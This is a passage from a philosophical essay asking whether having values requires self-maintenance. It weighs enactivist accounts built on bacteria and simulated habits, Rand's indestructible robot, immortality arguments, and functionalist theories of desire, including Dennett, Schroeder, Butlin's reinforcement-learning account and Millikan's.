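Suppose a bacterium's sugar sensor also responds to saccharin, a sweetener that this bacterium cannot use as food. The bacterium detects saccharin and swims towards it. It starts with 10 units of energy, and swimming doubles its losses from 1 unit a minute to 2. After three minutes it has 4 units left and has gained nothing. Even if it then stops swimming, it will run out of energy at minute 7 instead of minute 10.

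The numbers are again invented, but the situation is plausible, since *E. coli* swims towards some compounds it doesn't take up. The bacterium has made a mistake by the standard of its own metabolism. An observer can say this without knowing what the sensor evolved to detect or what anyone wanted the bacterium to do.

Enactivists need cases in which an organism is attracted to something bad for it. If whatever attracted an organism were automatically good for it, no organism could ever make a mistake, and calling its behaviour an evaluation would add nothing to a description of that behaviour.

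Xabier Barandiaran and Matthew Egbert built a formal model around this distinction in 2014. The model combines a simple simulated metabolism with a mechanism for swimming up a chemical gradient. The metabolism establishes the norm, and the swimming may or may not follow it.

Barandiaran and Egbert distinguish states in which a metabolism can sustain itself in its current surroundings from states in which it will die unless those surroundings change. They call the latter the "precarious region", using the word more narrowly than Di Paolo does. They then define a "normative field", which gives the change in the surroundings that would bring the system back to a viable state. Behaviour follows the norm if its effects correlate positively with that change.

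The cell with the energy store roughly illustrates this. In water that supplies 0.6 units a minute, it still loses 1 unit a minute, so its store falls by 0.4 units a minute and it will fail at minute 25. The norm calls for the supply to rise by 0.4 units a minute, which would stop the decline. Swimming towards more sugar raises the supply, but swimming towards saccharin doesn't, so a bacterium that swims towards saccharin violates a norm that its metabolism continues to set. It can still recover if it finds sugar in time, so it can do badly without being dead.

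Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo argue in *The only wrong cell is the dead one* that enactivists have mistaken dispositions for norms. They describe Manolo, a heavy smoker who is disposed to light up whenever he sees a cigarette. He stops after his doctor warns him about his lungs. He still has the disposition, at least for a while, but a norm now holds it in check. A bacterium is disposed to swim and tumble, but they see nothing in it that could serve as a norm.

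Heras-Escribano and colleagues also draw on Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following. A pupil learns to add 2 and gets every sum right with numbers below 1,000. When asked to add 2 to 1,000, he answers 1,004 and insists that he is still following the same rule, which was to add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that. If his own interpretation is the only standard, he can't be wrong. They conclude that following a norm requires an ability to tell what is correct from what merely seems correct, and that nobody acquires this ability without being corrected by others.

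The saccharin case is an answer to half of this argument. Whether the bacterium responded correctly doesn't depend on its response alone, because its energy store falls whatever its sensor registers. In species that ignore substances they can't metabolise, something like this check against energy even affects behaviour. So even without a teacher, being correct can differ from seeming correct.

However, the bacterium fooled by saccharin cannot draw that distinction itself. If valuing requires this ability, then bacteria don't value anything, and it is doubtful whether newborn babies do. If it doesn't, enactivists can still claim that bacteria value sugar, but this means only that the cell's response to sugar can succeed or fail, judged by whether it helps the cell maintain itself.

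### Does the argument read human experience into cells?

Jonas made the bolder claim that even the simplest organism is concerned about its own existence. He wrote that "life can be known only by life," meaning that we can recognise this concern because we are alive ourselves.

Villalobos and Ward (2016), in *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science*, call Jonas's reasoning anthropomorphic. On their reading, he finds concern and desire in his own experience and attributes early forms of them to every living thing. They argue that this violates a basic rule of science against positing unexplained purposes in nature. Enactivists should therefore either give up Jonas's inference or describe a kind of science that could allow it.

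Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, defend Jonas with five ideas from his work. First, scientists exclude purposes as a matter of method, so the fact that they don't find any is no evidence that none exist. Second, anyone who argues that purposes are unreal has a purpose, which is to convince people. Third, humans evolved from other organisms, so purposes are unlikely to have appeared only with us. Fourth, metabolism indicates which things are candidates for having purposes. Fifth, we perceive a living thing's purposes when we encounter it, rather than inferring them by analogy.

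Not all of these ideas apply to bacteria. The point about method removes an objection but provides no evidence. Hverven and Netland acknowledge that the point about self-contradiction applies only to human beings. Evolution makes it plausible that some other animals have purposes, but it doesn't follow that all organisms do. Purposes could have evolved later, as flight did in the lineage of birds. As for encounters, we can easily see what a dog wants when it stands at the door with its lead in its mouth, but we can see bacteria only through a microscope, where a drifting speck of dust can also look purposeful.

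Enactivists have another defence, which does not depend on Jonas. *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity*, a published reply to Villalobos and Ward, objects that they overlook enactivism's attempt to justify its claims about purpose scientifically. This is fair for much of the argument, because one can describe the cell's energy store, its dependence on sugar and its mistake about saccharin without consulting anyone's experience. The charge of projection applies when an enactivist adds that the cell is *concerned* about running out. Someone who makes only the modest claim about valuing can leave that out.

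Hverven and Netland themselves raise a difficulty for those who want to keep the concern. Jonas seems to credit other beings with purposes and minds according to how closely they resemble us, which overlooks how different other forms of life can be. It is also unclear which resemblances should count. Jonas would choose the metabolism we share with bacteria over the ability to converse that we share with language models, but he needs a reason for this choice that doesn't itself rest on resemblance.

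## Self-sacrifice, habits and the indestructible robot

Enactivists define the value of a situation by how much it affects the viability of a precarious process. For a bacterium, that process is metabolism, so sugar is good and poison is bad, which seems sensible. The definition is harder to apply to people, who often want things that don't help their metabolism and occasionally want things that will kill them. It also implies that a being with nothing to lose would have no values, although it is easy to imagine such a being caring about something.

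### Values that don't serve survival

A woman who smokes with her morning coffee is damaging her lungs and probably knows it. Others risk far more. In July 1909 the suffragette Marion Wallace Dunlop refused food in a London prison because the authorities would not treat her as a political prisoner. They released her after 91 hours, but some later hunger strikers starved to death. A father who swims badly may go into a rough sea after his daughter, knowing he probably won't get back.

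The smoker may wish she didn't smoke. The hunger striker uses the danger to her life to pressure the authorities, and she would much rather win and eat. The father would also rather survive, but he accepts death for something he won't be there to enjoy.

One way to fit all of them into the theory is to trace every value back to metabolism. According to Di Paolo and colleagues, Andreas Weber seems to have taken this view in 2003, a year after his paper with Varela. He called metabolic value "existential value" and thought that everything else of value to an organism derived from it. Di Paolo and colleagues disagree. They say that metabolism may explain how addiction works, but it doesn't follow that smoking is about survival in the way breathing is.

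A defender of Weber could correctly point out that nobody can smoke, protest or love a child without a working metabolism. But the fact that these activities depend on metabolism doesn't show that metabolism explains why people do them. A violinist needs oxygen to play, but a sonata's effect on her oxygen supply doesn't explain why she chose it.

Evolution may well explain why the father cares, since parents who protected their children left more descendants, and people today tend to be protective as a result. This doesn't help the enactivist, because the definition concerns the viability of a process going on in him now, and the survival of his genes in someone else doesn't keep that process going. Adoptive parents also take such risks.

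Di Paolo and colleagues think that an organism can contain several sources of value, which may conflict. Someone may take an overdose of sleeping pills intending to die, and the body will still work to stay alive. In an autoimmune disease, the body attacks itself, to the person's dismay. The overdose is the better example because the body and the person are each doing something that makes sense by their own standard, whereas an immune system that attacks healthy tissue may simply be malfunctioning.

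Weber's reduction might still work for simple organisms. Di Paolo and colleagues, following Jonas, rank living things by how much comes between an urge and its satisfaction. Some sulphur bacteria survive in marine sediment just by adjusting their internal organisation, whereas a swimming bacterium changes its relation to its surroundings. An animal can want or fear something at a distance. A human being can form an image of herself and be happy or frustrated with it. As more comes between urge and satisfaction, an organism's immediate needs have less influence on what things mean to it.

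### Several selves in one body

If metabolism isn't the only source of value, enactivists need to find other processes that fit the definition. In 1991, Varela suggested where to look by describing the organism as a "meshwork of selfless selves". He studied three of these selves. Autopoiesis gives a cell its identity, the immune system does the same for a many-celled body, and the nervous system produces what he called a neurocognitive identity. He allowed for others, from self-replicating molecules to selves that exist through language. Stendera (2022) explains in *Beyond Disintegration* that each unit is a self because it maintains itself, and selfless because it has no personal identity in the traditional sense and is never isolated from the larger system.

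Habits are the best-developed addition to Varela's list. Xabier Barandiaran has argued that a habit can sustain itself much as a metabolism does, because each performance makes the next one more likely. He and Matthew Egbert built a computer model of this in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (2014).

Their simulated robot's controller records the combinations of sensor readings and motor commands it passes through, and how they are changing. A record grows stronger when the robot returns to a similar state and fades when it doesn't. Strong records steer the robot, so it tends to repeat what it did the last time it was in that state. Suppose such a robot happens to circle a lamp. Each lap brings back the readings that led to circling, which strengthens the records that keep the robot circling. If someone removes the lamp, the readings stop and the habit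 fades. The habit therefore depends on the controller, the robot's body and the lamp together.

This is fairly close to a closed and precarious process, because neither the records nor the circling would last without the other. But Egbert and Barandiaran wrote the fading into the controller as a rule, so the habit's mortality is hardwired, like that of most simulated cells. The habit also lacks adaptivity, because nothing in the controller detects that a habit is fading and acts to save it.

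The smoker's habit does better on that count. If she goes without cigarettes, her craving grows for the first few days and makes her look for one. On the enactive account, a coffee break is good for the habit because it helps the habit continue, but bad for her lungs. The theory plausibly describes someone who is trying to quit smoking and feels pulled in two directions.

It leaves open which direction is hers. If she has promised her daughter that she will stop, she will probably identify with the promise and regard the craving as a nuisance. Yet the craving may sustain itself much better than the promise does. For Di Paolo and colleagues, how different kinds of value come together in a single self is one of the big unknowns, and they complain that Varela's phrase avoids the question.

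Promises belong to a kind of self that language makes possible. Di Paolo and colleagues describe how a person who decides to go on a diet or put up with the pain of a yoga class sets new aims for the body "like an alien presence". They think nobody could do this without growing up with language and the norms of a culture.

A hunger strike is an extreme case of the same thing. Dunlop was a suffragette partly because she and others kept acting as if she was one, and giving in would have made that harder. Refusing food supported her political identity but starved her body. The enactive account is right that food remains good for the metabolism even while the striker refuses it, since hunger strikers usually still get hungry.

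The account does not easily explain a striker who is prepared to die. Her political self will die with her body, so if that self valued only its own continuation, she should give up the strike at the last moment. An enactivist could reply that her identity is not confined to her body. Di Paolo and colleagues allow for self-sustaining processes that extend beyond the individual organism, and a movement may preserve a martyr's name and gain strength from her death.

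The reply is less convincing for the father. If the process he is continuing is his identity as a parent, it ends whether he stays on the beach and his daughter drowns or he dies saving her, so its continuation can't explain why he goes in. If the process that survives is instead the family, the rescue is good for the family, but this doesn't explain why it matters to him. People also drown trying to save strangers, with whom they share no family.

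It also mistakes what he cares about. If he took a drug that made him forget he ever had a daughter, he could stay on the beach and still think of himself as a decent man. He would surely refuse it, because he wants her to live and isn't trying to protect his idea of himself.

### Does the extension empty the original claim?

If enactivists can add identities freely, they can account for any value. When a man ruins himself for his football club, they can say that he is maintaining his identity as a supporter, and if he later gives up football for stamp collecting, they can say that he now has a collector's identity. This explains nothing if the only evidence for the identity is the value it is supposed to explain.

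Looking for the self-sustaining process first avoids this. Di Paolo and Thompson describe a test for closure in which an investigator stops one process and watches which others stop. The same test could in principle apply to habits. The investigator might stop the smoker from taking her coffee breaks for three months and see whether the wish to smoke fades. If it does, the habit depended on the breaks. If cigarettes also kept her going to the breaks, the two sustained each other in a loop.

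Other values may fail the test. A sailor who has no contact with his daughter for two years doesn't usually come home indifferent to her. Perhaps thinking about her every night sustained his love, but the investigator would need evidence that it would have faded otherwise. Without that evidence, the investigator has no grounds for calling his love a precarious process, and the definition provides no other way to count it as a source of value.

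The extended theory can therefore be tested, but it is less striking than the original claim that only living things have values, which excludes any machine that doesn't produce itself. The extended theory holds that values come only from precarious, self-sustaining patterns. This excludes fewer machines and makes it relevant whether a language model's dispositions work like habits.

Di Paolo and colleagues are aware of this, and they distinguish values that arise alongside autopoiesis from values that might arise independently of it. A smoking habit belongs to the first kind because it is, in their word, a "parasite" on the process of living. They ask where a self-sustaining process would get its purposes if it had nothing to do with any living organism, and for whom or what anything would have value. They leave open whether genuine values could exist without autopoiesis.

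Enactivists could insist on a living body, but they would need a reason, since the robot's circling sustains itself without a living body. The most natural reason is that a habit is not a subject, so the lamp isn't good for anyone. This seems right, but it applies to the smoker's habit as well. Her craving matters because she feels it, and the habit's dependence on practice doesn't explain how the craving comes to matter to her. A precarious pattern may set a standard for what helps or harms it, but that isn't enough for anything to matter to the pattern.

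### The indestructible robot

The novelist Ayn Rand, who called her philosophy Objectivism, reached a conclusion close to the enactivists' with a shorter argument. In "The Objectivist Ethics", an essay from the early 1960s, she defined a value as something that one acts to gain or keep. She held that such action requires an alternative, and that the only fundamental one is existence or nonexistence. On her account, living organisms face this alternative because they die unless they act in a particular way, whereas matter changes form but never ceases to exist. Her description of life as "a process of self-sustaining and self-generated action" is close to Jonas's.

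In a passage reproduced by the Ayn Rand Institute, Rand asked her readers to imagine an immortal, indestructible robot that moves and acts but that nothing can affect or change. She concluded that it could have no values because "it would have nothing to gain or to lose".

Rand's robot can be neither destroyed nor changed in any respect, and these two conditions need separating. An indestructible robot might still see, learn and remember, but a robot that nothing can change could not, because even seeing a stone requires the stone to change the state of a sensor. An unchangeable robot also couldn't find out whether it had succeeded at anything. It would probably have no values, but for a reason that has little to do with death. A fairer test of Rand's claim is a being that can take in information but cannot be harmed.

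The philosopher Robert Nozick seems to have had something like this in mind in his 1971 article "On the Randian Argument". He asked why the robot couldn't read *Atlas Shrugged*, Rand's best-known novel, find its arguments convincing and act on its values. Harry Binswanger, an Objectivist philosopher, answered him in a long 1977 letter, now on the website Check Your Premises. Nozick put the letter with other papers he meant to read and told Binswanger that there were many of them.

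Binswanger first answers, half-jokingly, that the arguments that would convince the robot include the argument that it can't have values. His serious answer is that the robot would have no goals, whatever it did after reading the book. Suppose it gathers stones into piles and leaves footprints as it goes. Binswanger asks what makes the piles its goal and the footprints a mere effect. A heart's pumping differs from its noise because the pumping benefits the organism. Nothing benefits the robot, so he sees no basis for making such a distinction between the piles and the footprints.

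But one can also distinguish the robot's target from a side effect without asking who benefits. Someone could kick over a pile to see whether the robot rebuilds it, block the robot's usual path to see whether it finds another, and sweep away the footprints to see whether it goes back to replace them. If the robot repairs the piles and ignores the footprints, it is aiming at piles in some sense, although it gains nothing from them. Binswanger could fairly say that this is not enough for valuing, since a thermostat also restores a temperature.

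Objectivists have defended the robot argument in two other ways. The Atlas Society's *immortality and value* takes Rand's point to be that an immortal would not *need* values. But people have many things they don't need, and a being could have values without needing them to stay alive. The same article says that real technology will never produce such a being, partly because nothing has an infinite power supply. That is probably correct, but it doesn't affect the argument. Rand used the robot to make a point about the concept of value, and either side can use an impossible example to do that.

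### A rescuer who risks nothing

Rand's question "of value to whom and for what?" can mean "who cares about this?" or "who is better off because of this?" Huemer's *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"* reconstructs her argument as numbered premises, the first of which is that value is relative to an agent. One can accept that premise in the sense that every value needs someone who cares, without concluding that whoever cares must also stand to benefit.

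Imagine a woman who can't be injured, starved or killed, but who can see, hear, learn and remember like anyone else. She hears a boy screaming in a burning house and walks in. He isn't in the first room, so she tries the second, finds him, shields him from the flames with her coat and carries him out. Then she stops, because he is safe. She was never in danger, and she is no better off than before.

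She had no reason to act for her own survival, since nothing threatened it. In that limited sense Rand was right about indestructible beings. But the woman did face an alternative, since the boy would either burn or not, and the difference mattered enough to her to determine what she did. The robot argument therefore supports the claim that an invulnerable being could not value its own survival as something to work for, but not the claim that it could not value anything. An essay published by IEET, a think tank sympathetic to human enhancement, also holds that an indestructible robot with human abilities would have values and motivation.

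An enactivist can object that the example assumes what it should prove. Readers imagine an ordinary woman, whose concern for others grew out of a life of hunger, pain and dependence, and then remove the danger. It isn't clear that anything could acquire such concern without first having been vulnerable. This is a fair objection to using the example as evidence of where care comes from, but it would not show that her concern stops being a value once she is safe. A soldier who learned loyalty in combat may still be loyal to his friends in retirement.

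Another possible reply is that she could still lose her kindness. Because she might become callous, her caring self is, on the extended theory, a precarious identity that she maintains by helping people. To test this reply, suppose her character cannot change either. Her concern for children would then be perfectly stable. It is hard to see why this would make it any less a concern, though some people's intuitions do change at this point.

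Theologians have argued about a similar case for centuries. Thomas Aquinas taught that God loves his creatures although nothing can harm or change him. Jürgen Moltmann replied in *The Crucified God* (1972) that a being who cannot suffer cannot love. Their disagreement is more about suffering than death, and the woman in the example could meet Moltmann's condition, since the boy's screams may distress her without damaging her. Enactivists could argue that valuing requires the possibility of suffering, but that would be a different theory, because a being could suffer without having to keep itself going.

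### Could immortals value what we value?

Several philosophers who don't share Rand's views have also doubted that our values would stay the same in an endless life. Bernard Williams, in "The Makropulos Case" (1973), took his example from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos, who has drunk an elixir of life, is 342 years old but has stayed at the age of 42 for 300 years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, and she refuses another dose. Williams argued that an endless life would make a person bored and indifferent in this way unless her character changed so much that the future was hardly hers.

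Elina's problem is mainly that her values don't last. She presumably cared about many things when she was young but lost interest through repetition. She also isn't strictly immortal, since a dose of the elixir lasts only about 300 years and she will die if she declines the next one. Her story may be a warning about how long a human being can keep her values, but it doesn't show that an immortal could never have any.

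Martha Nussbaum argued in "Mortal Immortals" (1989) that many human values depend on our limits. Someone who can't die can't show courage by risking her life. The gods of Greek myth have affairs and quarrels, but they can't make the sacrifices for each other that mortal parents and friends make. On this view immortals would have different values from ours, which is a weaker claim than Rand's. Nussbaum later doubted the argument. An immortal who could still feel pain, for instance, would have some use for courage.

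Samuel Scheffler came closest to Rand in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He pointed out that we understand a life as having stages and a limited length, and that ideas such as danger, illness, safety and loss get much of their sense from the possibility of death. We also have to decide what matters most because we don't have time for everything. He doubted that beings who never ran out of time would organise their lives around values.

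This is a stronger case than the robot, but it works best for a world in which everybody is immortal. The woman in the burning house lives among people who can die, and she understands danger because the boy is in danger. He has perhaps three minutes, and if another house is burning at the far end of the street, she will have to choose between them. Other people's mortality gives her priorities even though she is immortal herself.

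Stendera compares enactivism with transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human limitations. The enactivist Tom Froese has argued that the two conflict. If the threat of falling apart is what enables an organism to have concerns, ending death would remove the basis for caring about anything.

Stendera replies that transhumanists mostly want to reduce precariousness, not to abolish it. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns against ageing, prefers the word "amortality" to "immortality", partly because people who no longer aged could still die. The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that a posthuman might still be vulnerable and dependent. Someone with a lifespan of a thousand years would still have to eat and could still be hit by a bus. Stendera adds that wanting a longer life may itself express the drive to keep going that enactivists find in every organism.

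Even so, Stendera sees two difficulties. The first is that people who were much less precarious than their neighbours might find it hard to share projects with them. For example, a friend with sixty years left and a friend with nine hundred might disagree about whether to spend ten years building a boat. The second is that transhumanists tend to regard limits as obstacles, while enactivists regard some of them as conditions for having a mind at all. Stendera adds that this doesn't make hardship good or give anyone a reason to preserve it.

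### When a meal buys nothing

A numerical example clarifies the difference between reducing precariousness and removing it. The cell that starts with 10 units of energy survives for 10 divided by its rate of loss. If it eats a meal of 5 units at the start, it survives for 15 divided by that rate, so the meal adds 5 divided by the rate. The last column includes only the time added within the first hour.

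| Energy lost per minute | Survival without the meal | Survival with the meal | Time the meal adds | Time added within the first hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 0.5 units | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 0.25 units | 40 minutes | 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 0.2 units | 50 minutes | 75 minutes | 25 minutes | 10 minutes |
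| 0.1 units | 100 minutes | 150 minutes | 50 minutes | none |
| 0.01 units | 1,000 minutes | 1,500 minutes | 500 minutes | none |
| 0 units | no limit | no limit | none | none |

As the loss rate falls toward zero, the time the meal adds to the cell's life grows without limit. At a loss of a millionth of a unit a minute, the meal would add five million minutes, or about nine and a half years. At zero loss, the cell survives forever with or without the meal, so the meal adds nothing. So if a meal's value is the time it adds, food becomes more valuable as the cell becomes safer, but becomes worthless once the loss reaches zero.

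Within a fixed hour, the value of the meal does not jump in this way. As the cell's loss slows, the value rises to 20 minutes at a quarter of a unit a minute, then falls to zero at a sixth of a unit a minute, when the cell can last the hour on its own store. By this measure, the meal has no value at that rate even though the cell is still precarious.

Other measures give other results. The meal lengthens the cell's remaining life by half at every rate of loss above zero. It also moves the cell 5 units further from starvation at every rate, including zero, though this distance would protect a cell with no losses only if something could suddenly drain its store.

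The enactive definition is based on how much a situation affects viability, but it doesn't specify which measure to use or how far ahead to look. An enactivist might set the time horizon by how far ahead the organism's responses take account of its needs. That would be a short time for a bacterium, but it could be forty years for a person who saves for old age. With a horizon set this way, the definition could give workable answers about food.

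If value is the time gained, a less vulnerable being has more to lose, until it is so invulnerable that it can't lose any time. The numbers therefore also count against the idea that things matter more to a being the more vulnerable it is. Someone who could expect to live for a thousand years would lose far more by being killed by a bus than someone of ninety, and might reasonably be more careful in traffic.

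The measure correctly assigns food zero value for a cell whose survival is already certain, because food can't help it survive. But it also assigns zero value to everything else. No event can affect the viability of the woman in the burning house, so by this measure the boy's rescue and his death both have zero value for her. The result is worse for the father in the sea, because the rescue has a large negative value for his metabolism at the moment when he wants it more than anything. An enactivist can accept both results by treating viability as a measure of what is good *for* a self-maintaining process, and leaving what someone cares about to another part of the theory. An enactivist who insists that viability measures all value would have to say that the woman doesn't value the boy's life, and nothing in her behaviour supports that.

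## Functionalist accounts of values without self-maintenance

The woman who carries the boy out of the burning house has nothing to lose, but functionalists think she still values his life. They disagree about what it means for her to value it.

Enactivists argue that a bacterium values sugar because it needs to keep itself going. To exclude the woman, they must also claim that only self-maintenance gives a system its own norms, and that valuing is always sensitivity to such norms. Each functionalist account rejects at least one of these two further claims.

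Two test cases help in comparing the accounts. The first is a thermostat, and an account that implies it values warmth is probably too broad. The second is a 1987 thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by pure chance, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and writes philosophy. He has no ancestors and has never learned anything, but he seems to want his dinner as much as Davidson would have, so denying that he wants anything requires a good reason. Enactivists can agree that food is good for him, because his metabolism works from the first second.

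### The role a desire plays

The simplest causal account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) is that an organism desires something if it is disposed to act so as to bring that thing about. This is too broad, since a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter but has no desire to. If we applied the account to machines, it would also imply that a thermostat desires a room at twenty degrees, because it is disposed to bring the room to that temperature.

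The usual fix is to add belief to the account, so that someone who desires a mango is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to get her one. She will look in the fridge, and if it is empty she may go to the shop or ask a friend. Pettit (1998) points out in *Desire* that this defines desire by the job it does together with belief, not by a feeling. The thermostat can do only one thing. If someone disconnects the heater, it will keep its switch closed in a freezing room, which is hard to see as acting on a belief about what would work.

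Dennis Stampe found a counterexample to this version too. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault may end up serving that way, even though he badly wants to avoid a double fault.

Many functionalists therefore count a state as a desire if it plays enough of several roles. Someone who desires a thing typically acts to get it, takes pleasure in seeming to have it, thinks it good and notices reasons in its favour. The tennis player's state plays only one of these roles.

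The woman in the burning house has all the features of desire. She tries the second room when the first is empty, is relieved when the boy is safe, and would have been horrified to find him dead. None of this depends on whether the fire can hurt her. The encyclopedia's list of features includes a tendency to desire what one needs to survive and reproduce, but an agent can lack that tendency and still have desires if it has enough of the other features. Swampman also has desires from the start, because his brain states affect one another and his behaviour just as Davidson's did.

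A bacterium probably has too few of the features to have values. Someone who holds this view can therefore reject the enactivist's conclusion even about bacteria, by arguing that sensitivity to metabolic needs is not enough for valuing. The account's weakness is that it doesn't specify what counts as enough, so it gives no clear answer about an agent that plans and reasons but takes no pleasure in anything.

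### Desires as patterns in behaviour

Interpretationists look at the behaviour of the whole system rather than its internal states. In "Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?", Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that having beliefs and desires in this sense doesn't require consciousness and that very simple creatures could qualify. Goldstein and Lederman apply the approach to a chatbot in "What Does ChatGPT Want?".

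Daniel Dennett gives the best-known version in *True Believers* (1981), which describes a method of prediction he calls the intentional stance. The predictor treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. Dennett holds that if this method reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires.

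To show that these are more than a convenient fiction, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict from physics alone every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. Unless they see that he wants the shares, they miss the fact that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. Similarly, they could calculate the woman's path through the burning house without seeing that she would have used the back stairs if the front ones had collapsed.

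Some writers on AI safety use "want" in much this way. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* gives the example of a blender, which nobody thinks wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to think it did want to.

Dennett's definition needs some limit, because one could "predict" that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to. He excludes the lectern because this supposition gives us no prediction we didn't already have. He counts the thermostat as a degenerate case. Its half-dozen belief-like states are barely about temperature, since the same device could control the water level in a tank. But if engineers gave it a way to see shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel, it would become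 harder and harder to use for anything except heating rooms. Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which it begins to have a real representation of the world.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a unity condition for attributing desires, which thermostats fail. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. The animal's desire for food unites them. In a thermostat, one mechanism explains every case, so mentioning a desire adds no unity. This seems a better place to draw the line than Dennett's, and it doesn't depend on whether the system is alive.

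Swampman is as predictable as Davidson was, so by Dennett's definition he has desires. Davidson, also an interpretationist, disagreed. He thought Swampman couldn't mean house by the word "house", because Swampman had never learned the word from anyone or used it to refer to a house. Interpretationists can therefore disagree about Swampman, depending on whether they let the interpreter consider the past.

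An enactivist might object that the method relies on biology to get started. Dennett begins by attributing the desires a system ought to have, and for people he lists survival first, then the absence of pain, and then food and comfort. That list would be little help with an invulnerable being, but an interpreter could still learn what the woman wants by watching her enter one burning house after another. In a footnote, Dennett considers "invulnerable entities" and doubts that we would call them intelligent, but he means ones with no use for observing, predicting or communicating, and the woman does all three.

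A causal-role theorist needs evidence of the right states inside the system, whereas an interpretationist can work from behaviour. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, prefer to start from behaviour for language models because they consider current methods of matching internal states to desires too fragile.

### Reward and learning

In *Three Faces of Desire*, Schroeder (2004) links desire to motivation, pleasure and reward, and argues that reward is the essential part. Most philosophers choose motivation instead. On Schroeder's account, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, in which good results strengthen whatever led to them.

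His argument is partly neurological. The brain's dopamine-releasing reward system seems to be a common cause of the actions, the pleasure and some of the thoughts that go with desire. Carolyn Morillo had already identified this system's activity with pleasure. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that rats without a working reward system can still enjoy tastes, which suggests that the system's activity causes pleasure rather than being the same thing as pleasure.

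The account gives a good explanation of desires that nobody can act on. A man may want a committee to decide in his favour whatever he does. He cannot act on this desire, but the news that he has won can still work as a reward. The account also implies that a creature unable to move or feel could desire sunny days, provided it could represent them and learn in the right way, which critics find hard to believe.

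A thermostat has no desires because it doesn't learn. Swampman has a fully working reward system, so he probably has desires, as long as his brain states count as representing anything.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, develops a related account of what it takes for an artificial system to have goals. It relies on reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a numerical reward after each action. In one common method, Q-learning, the program estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After acting, it calculates the error in its estimate:

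error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the program has just received, Q(s, a) is its old estimate for the action it took, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The program then adjusts the old estimate to reduce the error.

Suppose a robot stands in a hallway. If it turns right, it earns 1 point and the round ends. If it turns left, it earns nothing but enters a room with a box, and opening the box earns 10 points and ends the round. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects half of each error. In the first round the robot happens to turn left. The error is 0, so nothing changes. It then opens the box, the error is 10, and the estimate for opening the box rises to 5. When it turns left in the second round, the error is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5,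 and the estimate for turning left rises to 2.25. The estimate for turning right can never exceed 1. After two rounds the robot rates turning left above turning right, although turning left has never itself earned a point.

Butlin argues that such a system has a goal because it has learned to choose actions for their consequences. He contrasts it with AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, AlexNet received the right answer for each picture, and its own answers did not affect which picture came next. In his view, it has a function, as a heart does, but no goal. Butlin (2023) later argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems which use a model of their surroundings to look ahead can do something we could reasonably call acting for reasons.

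On Butlin's account, whether a system is an agent depends on its history. If an engineer trained a second network to copy the robot's moves, it would turn left in the same hallway, but Butlin would not call it an agent, because its training took no account of what turning left leads to. He accepts that Swampman is not an agent at first either. The robot remains an agent if someone switches off its learning, since its past learning still explains what it does. Schroeder's definition seems to give the opposite answer for Swampman and for the robot with its learning switched off, because Swampman can learn now and the robot no longer can.

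Neither account requires the reward to have anything to do with survival. The robot's points don't charge its battery.

### Functions from the past

Ruth Millikan gave the classic selection-history account in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). On her view, the function of a heart is to pump blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helps explain why hearts exist today. A heart that has stopped is still supposed to pump, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did. The organisational account has trouble with this case because it bases a part's function on what the part currently does for the body.

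Applied to the mind, the idea is that a desire is a state whose function is to produce certain actions. This handles the case of Stampe's tennis player, because beliefs about double faults do not have the function of causing them.

Millikan thus agrees with enactivists that a mind requires norms, but she denies that a system's present self-maintenance supplies them. If other processes can do what natural selection does, they may supply norms too. Butlin argues that learning from feedback is such a process. Learning acts on a single system rather than a population, but as in natural selection, feedback from the effects that features have on the surroundings determines which features persist. Training a neural network preserves the combinations of weights that have the right effects. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise hold that the training of language models meets the selection condition in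 theories of this kind.

Something can persist because of an effect without that effect being its function, though. Butlin mentions a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it, but nobody thinks that poisoning people is the leak's function. He therefore follows Nicholas Shea in counting only persistence that results from particular processes, including natural selection and learning from feedback.

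Having a function is not enough for having values, since a heart has a function but doesn't want anything. A thermostat also has a function, which it owes to its designers. To exclude both, selection-history theorists usually borrow from the causal-role account the requirement that a state must work together with beliefs to produce action if it is to count as a value.

The main difficulty for Millikan's account is Swampman, a chance duplicate of a person. He has no ancestors and no past, so on her account his heart has no function and he has no desires, even if he is shouting for water. Millikan accepted this because she thought that members of a biological or psychological kind are united by a shared history, which Swampman lacks. Her position is coherent, but the causal-role theorist's and the enactivist's are more believable. The problem matters less for actual machines. Unlike Swampman,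 a copied program resembles its original because someone copied it, so it can inherit the original's functions.

### Wanting something and valuing it

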